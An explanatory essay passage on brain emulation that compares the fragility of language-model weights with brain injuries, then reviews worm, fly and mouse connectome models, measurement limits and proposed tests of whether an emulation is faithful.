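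Later work found similar weak points in a newer design, which sends each piece of text through only a few of a model's many sub-networks, or "experts". In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), Zunhai Su and colleagues removed three of the 6,144 experts in a model called Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it began to produce repetitive, uninformative text. A stroke that destroys an equally small share of a brain typically does not damage speech to a comparable degree. Despite this fragility, anyone with a hard drive can copy either model perfectly.

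Nobody can measure a synapse as exactly as a computer can read a digital weight, but people also make inexact copies of language models. Engineers often save memory by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4. This changes nearly every weight, but a good version still works almost as well as the original. Yu and colleagues found that even crude rounding worked better if it left the critical weight unchanged. The same model can therefore tolerate small errors in billions of weights but fail completely if it loses one particular weight.

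The comparison shows that "no inexact copy can work" doesn't follow from "small damage can be disastrous". It doesn't show that brains tolerate as much rounding as language models do, because a model's weights and a brain's synapses do different jobs. It also suggests that a brain scan would need the most precision at the synapses whose loss would do the most harm. Engineers can find a model's critical weights by deleting them and observing the effect, then restore the model. Stroke researchers have had to rely on damage that occurs by chance, and their maps show regions measured in millimetres or more. Nobody has a comparable map of which individual synapses matter most to a person.

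### What fragility requires of a copy

Personality changes after strokes also support copying in one respect. If a small lesion can remove someone's drive and a dopamine drug can largely restore it, that drive depends on the physical state of the brain, as people who want to copy brains have always assumed. If character survived every injury unchanged, the evidence would be much worse for them because they would not know what to scan.

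Brain injuries show that certain structures are necessary for the mind, but not that copying their organisation would be enough to reproduce it, just as a car needs petrol but can't run on a diagram of it. Cold-arrest operations suggest that memory and character can survive a complete stop in brain activity if the brain's structure is preserved. Neither kind of evidence shows which features of that structure a computer would have to reproduce, or whether the copy would feel anything.

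Fragility does make the first measurement of a brain harder. A scan that was accurate on average could still produce a badly changed person if it missed a few hubs, long fibres or chemical settings. This difficulty would largely disappear once there was a good model, because computers could copy the file exactly and check it for errors. Damage to the model need not be permanent, as it can be in a living brain, because the model could be restored from a backup.

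How accurate the measurement has to be depends on the purpose. For brain-like activity, many settings can produce the same rhythm, which suggests a fairly wide tolerance. Human-level ability requires more than good test scores. KD had a normal IQ but couldn't keep a job until the drugs restored his motivation. A copy that had somebody else's kind of motivation instead of KD's would still meet this standard if it could do the job.

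A copy of KD himself would have to be outgoing, be fond of music and remember his friends. Errors too small to affect anyone's ability to work could matter, because a synapse that is unimportant for people in general might help store one of his memories. Engineers could try to treat a listless copy by adjusting its dopamine, as KD's doctors did with him, but no adjustment would restore a memory that the scan never recorded.

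## How much biological detail a copy needs

Anyone who plans to copy a brain has to decide beforehand what the scan should record, because no later adjustment can restore a memory that the scan missed. The human-scale simulations used only simple neurons, their connections and their spikes. A living brain also has chemicals that change how whole regions respond, cells that aren't neurons, and wiring that keeps changing. If brains have scale separation at the level of spikes, a modeller can replace all of these with a modest set of numbers.

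Nobody has settled how much biological detail a copy needs at minimum. Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that any viable emulation needs a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and chemical systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with activity. No existing model has all four. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can show which details are essential, and the best experiments so far are on animals small enough for researchers to compare a model with the actual animal.

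### Fast reactions and slow chemistry

One argument would shorten the list without any new experiments. It comes up in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about a plan to upload human brains before 2040:

1. People react quickly, so the individual neurons involved must respond faster still.
2. In that time a chemical can diffuse across the gap at a synapse, but not much farther.
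3. Everything outside the synapses must therefore be electrical.
4. Electrical signals in tissue depend on voltage differences across cell membranes.
5. So thinking depends only on membranes and synapses, and a copy can leave out gene regulation and most of the cell's interior.

The second step is sound. A molecule takes roughly

$$t \approx \frac{x^2}{2D}$$

to diffuse a distance x, where D is about 500 square micrometres a second for a small molecule in water. Crossing a synaptic gap of 20 nanometres takes less than a microsecond. Travelling ten micrometres, about the width of a cell body, takes a tenth of a second, and a tenth of a millimetre takes ten seconds.

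But a chemical that is too slow to take part in a reaction can still affect what the reaction will be. Let s stand for fast variables such as voltages, θ for slow ones such as hormone levels and the number of receptors at each synapse, and I for the input:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = f(s, \theta, I), \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \varepsilon\, g(s, \theta)$$

Because ε is small, the slow chemistry θ hardly changes in half a second, so a model can hold it constant during a single reaction. Over a week θ may change a great deal, and those changes include moods and much of learning. KD, the stroke patient whose drive returned on dopamine drugs, shows how much one slow variable can matter. The scan therefore still has to capture the present value of θ, and the model has to update it afterwards.

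The participant who presents the argument also thinks people take it too far. Membranes contain many kinds of protein, and probably at least dozens of them process signals differently. Much of what a person remembers may lie in the relative numbers of receptors at different synapses, which might not be apparent from a neuron's shape. The participant estimates about a 70 per cent chance that these proteins will block the plan, and about a 30 per cent chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, will.

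### What a model of spikes leaves out

Six features come up repeatedly in discussions of what a copy needs. Each has a plausible shortcut:

| Feature | What it does | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulators, such as dopamine | Change how strongly many neurons respond | A level for each region |
| Neuropeptides | Carry signals between neurons, often outside synapses | A list of which neurons send and receive each one |
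| Glia | Support neurons and regulate synapses | A few slow variables |
| Gap junctions | Let current flow directly between neurons | One conductance per junction |
| Dendrites | Combine inputs before they reach the cell body | Several compartments per neuron |
| Growth and plasticity | Add, remove and adjust connections | A learning rule |

Gap junctions are the easiest to model. To a first approximation, the current through one is its conductance multiplied by the voltage difference between the two neurons it connects. They are difficult to find, though, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that existing scans often miss some.

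It also seems possible to simplify dendrites, though not by much. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The networks needed five to eight layers to match its spikes closely. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the detailed model, a single hidden layer was enough. The networks imitated a model rather than a living cell, but the result suggests that the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron used in both human-scale simulations is too simple for some purposes.

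The best evidence that glia can matter comes from zebrafish larvae. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues put larvae in a virtual environment where swimming didn't move them forward. As failed attempts accumulated, activity built up in the glia, and the fish stopped trying. When the researchers silenced those glia, the fish were less likely to give up. A model with only neurons would miss this effect, but adding a single running total of recent failures might reproduce it.

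Neuromodulators are hard to represent with a single level for each brain region, because the same chemical can affect neighbouring neurons differently, depending on their receptors. Plasticity is also hard to copy, because mapping synapses destroys the brain. A scan captures one moment, and nobody can scan the same brain again after it has learned something, so the rules for change have to come from experiments on other brains.

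### A complete map of a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome, which has about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. A home computer can easily run a network of this size, but critics of brain emulation often point out that nobody has built a model that does everything a worm does.

Part of the explanation is that the map shows where the synapses are but doesn't reliably show whether each one excites or inhibits. Rakowski and Karbowski (2017), in *Optimal synaptic signaling connectome for locomotory behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans*, tried to work this out for a circuit of just seven neurons. If every neuron in such a circuit contacted the other six, there would be 42 connections and 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible combinations of excitatory and inhibitory connections.

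Researchers also lack measurements of how most of the worm's neurons behave. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models with generalization capability for non-spiking neurons* criticises most worm models for giving every neuron the same settings and for using a type of model neuron that doesn't behave like the worm's. Most of the worm's neurons probably don't spike.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons. They engineered worms so that light could activate one neuron at a time while a microscope recorded calcium, a sign of activity, in the others. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,427 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. At least 1,314 pairs passed a strict test for a reliable response.

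They then ran the same experiment in a simulation based on the connectome. Pairs of neurons with a strong predicted response tended to have a larger real one, but overall the agreement was worse than if they had predicted the average response for every pair. When they adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to improve the match, without adding new connections, the agreement improved but was still poor.

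Neuropeptides explain some of the mismatch. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would stay quiet. These responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. Across the head, 53 of the 1,314 reliable connections (4 per cent) vanished in the mutants. This is a lower limit on the share that uses neuropeptides, because a pair of neurons that also communicated through synapses would keep some response.

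The worm may depend on this kind of signal more than a person does. By the diffusion formula, a small molecule can cross the worm's 50-micrometre body in two or three seconds but needs more than a quarter of an hour to travel a millimetre. Randi and colleagues note that diffusion may suit a tiny animal unusually well. But mammals have neuropeptides throughout the cortex, and these can still affect nearby neurons.

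A later study, *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, is much more favourable to the map. It describes a simple linear model that allows connections only where the worm has synapses. The researchers fitted the strengths of these connections to recordings of worms whose neurons they had activated with light, then tested the model on other worms. Its predictions correlated with the measured responses 92 per cent as strongly as measurements from two groups of worms correlated with each other. Shuffling the connectome made the predictions much worse, and adding connections that the worm doesn't have didn't improve them.

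So the wiring contains a great deal of useful information, but the researchers needed recordings of activity to extract it. Neuropeptides may also still be important, because the fitted strengths could be compensating for them by sending a signal along a chain of synapses when it really travels by diffusion. Such a model would predict normal worms well, but it couldn't predict what the mutation does because it would have no neuropeptide signaling to remove. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, it would be a simulation of that part of the worm and not an emulation.

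Some evidence from the worm supports scale separation at a coarser level than the neuron. eLife's *Why a brain is more than the sum of its parts* describes a model that treats the nervous system as a whole and can predict what a worm will do next. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) builds on a finding that the worm's behaviour alone gives a good approximation of its neural activity, and its model treats neurons as independent of one another once the behaviour is known. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of about 15 neurons, driven by over 100 others, that reproduces the seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and backwards.

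These models describe movement, and a model can predict a worm's next turn without containing what the worm has learned. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, also found that some neurons change which behaviour they represent as the animal's state changes. A summary that works in one state may therefore fail in another.

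The most ambitious models add a body. BAAIWorm, from 2024, simulates 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel, along with 96 muscles and an environment. Its only behaviour is moving towards a chemical, which it does in a realistic zigzag, and removing its synapses or gap junctions impairs its movement. Its builders checked only five of its neurons against direct electrical recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides.

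### What counts as a connectome

In a 2015 MIT Technology Review article, the worm researcher Michael Hendricks used *C. elegans* to argue that a map of connections isn't enough to simulate a nervous system. If uploading could work for any animal, he wrote, it should work for this one. Hayworth replied in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article* that the worm is hard to simulate because researchers don't know enough about how its types of neurons and synapses work. People who expect uploading assume that decades of separate experiments will supply this knowledge, so that a scan only has to show how one brain differs from the rest.

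Hayworth's best example is the retina. He argues that researchers know enough about retinal cells in general to tell from the wiring alone whether a given cell responds to a bright spot on a dark background or a dark spot on a bright one. He asked Hendricks whether, with equally good knowledge of worms, someone could look at a scan of one worm and tell whether it had learned to avoid a smell.

Hendricks answered that this could fail. He cited a study in which worms learned to avoid a taste when a form of the insulin receptor moved to certain synapses. As far as he knew, neither the connections nor the shapes of the synapses had changed, though nobody had checked with an electron microscope. He thought memories probably take several forms, some of which a structural map would miss.

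Robert McIntyre pointed out in the comments that Hendricks and Hayworth were using "connectome" in different senses. Hendricks meant a diagram of which neurons connect, while Hayworth meant everything an expert could infer from detailed images of the tissue, including each cell's type and the strength of its synapses. McIntyre agreed that the diagram isn't enough, and asked Hendricks which details would leave no trace in the images.

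The newer worm experiments support Hendricks on the diagram, since Randi and colleagues couldn't predict signals from it. They are also compatible with Hayworth's view, because the later model worked well once researchers had fitted its connections to activity. His question about learning remains the crucial one for copying a person. Researchers could test it by training only some worms, scanning them all, and asking someone to sort the scans without knowing which worms were trained. If that person did no better than chance, either the scans missed the memory or nobody yet knows how to read it. Labelling particular proteins could help distinguish these explanations.

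### Flies that feed and see

The adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and its models have made more impressive predictions than the worm's. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 127,400 of them as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, using a connectome with over 50 million synapses. They set the strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j by a simple rule:

$$w_{ij} = W \times n_{ij} \times \sigma_i$$

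Here n is the number of synapses, and σ is +1 or −1 depending on whether the neuron's predicted neurotransmitter excites or inhibits. W is the same for the whole brain and was the only number the researchers had to fit. They chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

They then activated other taste neurons in the model, as well as touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, and compared the results with real flies. Some checks used recordings of neural activity. In others, they silenced a neuron to see whether the fly needed it, or activated it with light to see whether it triggered feeding or grooming. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions were correct. The model also correctly suggested that one group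 of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

This is good evidence that wiring can account for a lot with very little chemistry, since the model left out gap junctions and treated dopamine as ordinary excitation. However, the team tested it mainly on two already well-understood circuits, which turn a touch or taste into a brief action. Its neurons were also silent until stimulated, unlike those of a living brain. Schons points out that the model didn't fly, socialise or learn.

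In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons without spikes and gave all neurons of the same type the same settings. They then trained the model to detect motion in film clips, adjusting the settings but not the wiring. Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome* reports that the model predicted the activity of 64 types of neuron. The predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although the team hadn't trained the model on recordings of neural activity.

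Knowing what the circuit is for supplied some of the information that the connectome lacked. That may be harder for a circuit involved in grief or ambition. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, note that a connectome leaves the properties of individual neurons open, so different settings might fit the same wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues think sparse wiring helps, because a connectome that rules out most possible connections leaves a modeller fewer connection strengths to estimate and fewer wrong solutions that can do the task. On this view, sparse wiring makes a brain easier to copy. They tested their idea about sparse wiring on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits.

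Other researchers have given simulated flies bodies. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments, and a 2024 version used the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues to follow another fly. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues reproduced real flies' walking and flight with a body controlled by an artificial neural network. They trained the network to imitate flies rather than building it from a connectome.

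A simulated fly can therefore move convincingly without a copied brain. Anyone who claims to have put an emulated fly in a body has to show how much of the movement comes from the connectome and how much from a separately trained controller. One test would be to shuffle the connectome and see whether the fly still walks. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported that scientists expected full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish to take another three to eight years.

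### A better fit can be a worse model

Researchers have combined wiring with activity for only a small piece of mouse brain. The MICrONS project recorded the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while it watched films, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In 2025, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used these data to show that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect, even after accounting for which neurons were close enough to touch. Rules like this could help modellers infer activity from wiring where they can't record it. But the mapped piece is only about 0.2 per cent of a mouse's brain, and many of its connections lead outside it.

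Modellers who have recordings of brain activity but no map of the wiring can fit a network to the activity alone. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, show why a good fit can mislead. They made two artificial circuits, each with 500 spiking neurons in two areas, A and B. In one circuit A influenced B but B did not influence A, and in the other the two areas influenced each other. They tuned the circuits so that their activity looked almost identical.

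They fitted two kinds of model to this activity. One was a generic neural network. The other followed some biological rules: its neurons spiked, each neuron either excited or inhibited all its targets, inhibitory neurons reached only their own area, and connections between areas were sparse. Then they disturbed area B in the circuits and the models, and measured how far the models' activity in area A was from the real thing. Lower numbers are better:

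| Model | Undisturbed, both circuits | Disturbed, one-way circuit | Disturbed, two-way circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic network | 0.16–0.17 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| All the biological rules | 0.18–0.19 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Neurons may both excite and inhibit | 0.18 | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| Inhibition may reach the other area | 0.18–0.20 | 0.54 | 1.19 |
| No spikes | 0.17–0.18 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

The generic network fitted the undisturbed activity best. But its error in predicting how often A became active averaged 48.5 percentage points when Sourmpis and colleagues switched B on or off, compared with 7 for the biological model. They found the same reversal in recordings from real mice.

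The last three rows show tests of which details matter. Leaving out spikes did little harm, while getting the signs or reach of the connections wrong did a lot. Some of these estimates are very uncertain, and a network of 500 artificial neurons is far simpler than a brain. Researchers can still use the method to test whether a detail is necessary, by removing it and seeing what the model can no longer predict.

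### What nobody can yet measure

Researchers can map a brain's structure much more easily than they can record its activity, because dead tissue keeps still and can be imaged over years. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for larval zebrafish. At $100 each, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons thinks newer methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron.

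Neural activity has to be recorded in a living animal. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, mostly too slowly to catch individual spikes. As the worm crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, which makes each neuron hard to follow. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons 20 times a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second, the rate Schons uses, would produce 860,000 times as much data.

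Chemistry is harder still to observe. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of modulating chemicals in these brains. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells in great detail but reveal little about which receptors and ion channels the cells contain. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve small structures, can also label particular proteins. Nobody yet knows how many proteins a scan would have to label.

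For human brains, modellers will have to infer activity from structure, using rules learned from smaller animals. This assumes the rules also hold in humans. That is doubtful for rules learned from the worm C. elegans, which has few spiking neurons and relies heavily on chemical signals outside its synapses.

### Injuring the model and the animal alike

The field has no agreed test of whether an emulation is faithful. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to cover behaviour and responses to deliberate disturbances, as well as how accurately the emulation predicts activity.

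The work on worms and mice suggests what such a test might look like:

1. Finish the model, and allow no further adjustments.
2. Choose disturbances that played no part in building it, such as silencing a neuron, blocking gap junctions or preventing the release of neuropeptides.
3. Apply each one to the model and to living animals.
4. Compare the changes in activity and behaviour over seconds, hours and days.
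5. Add a missing detail to the model and see whether its predictions improve.

Animals differ, so no model could match all of them exactly. A fair score would compare the model's agreement with an animal to the agreement between two animals:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{corr}(\Delta_{\text{model}},\ \Delta_{\text{animal}})}{\text{corr}(\Delta_{\text{animal 1}},\ \Delta_{\text{animal 2}})}$$

Each Δ is the change the disturbance causes. A score near 1 would mean the model predicts an animal's response about as well as another animal's response does.

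The fifth step would test scale separation directly. If adding neuropeptides didn't change any of the model's predictions, a modeller could leave them out for those predictions. If they made no difference over ten seconds but a large one over a day, the model would have to include them as slow variables and update them. A detail could also matter in worms but not in mice, so researchers would have to repeat the test in larger animals, though they couldn't ethically do most of it on people.

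This score measures whether a model behaves like a typical member of its species. Two worms of the same age can differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections and still behave much alike, so a model could score well without matching any particular worm. Copying an individual needs a harder test. Flies are good candidates for it because even genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as a preference for turning left or right. In 2020 Gerit Linneweber and colleagues found that left-right differences in the wiring of one group of visual neurons predicted how directly a fly walked towards an object. Researchers could record a fly's habits, scan its brain, and ask modellers who had never seen the fly to predict from the scan which way it usually turned and what it had learned to avoid.
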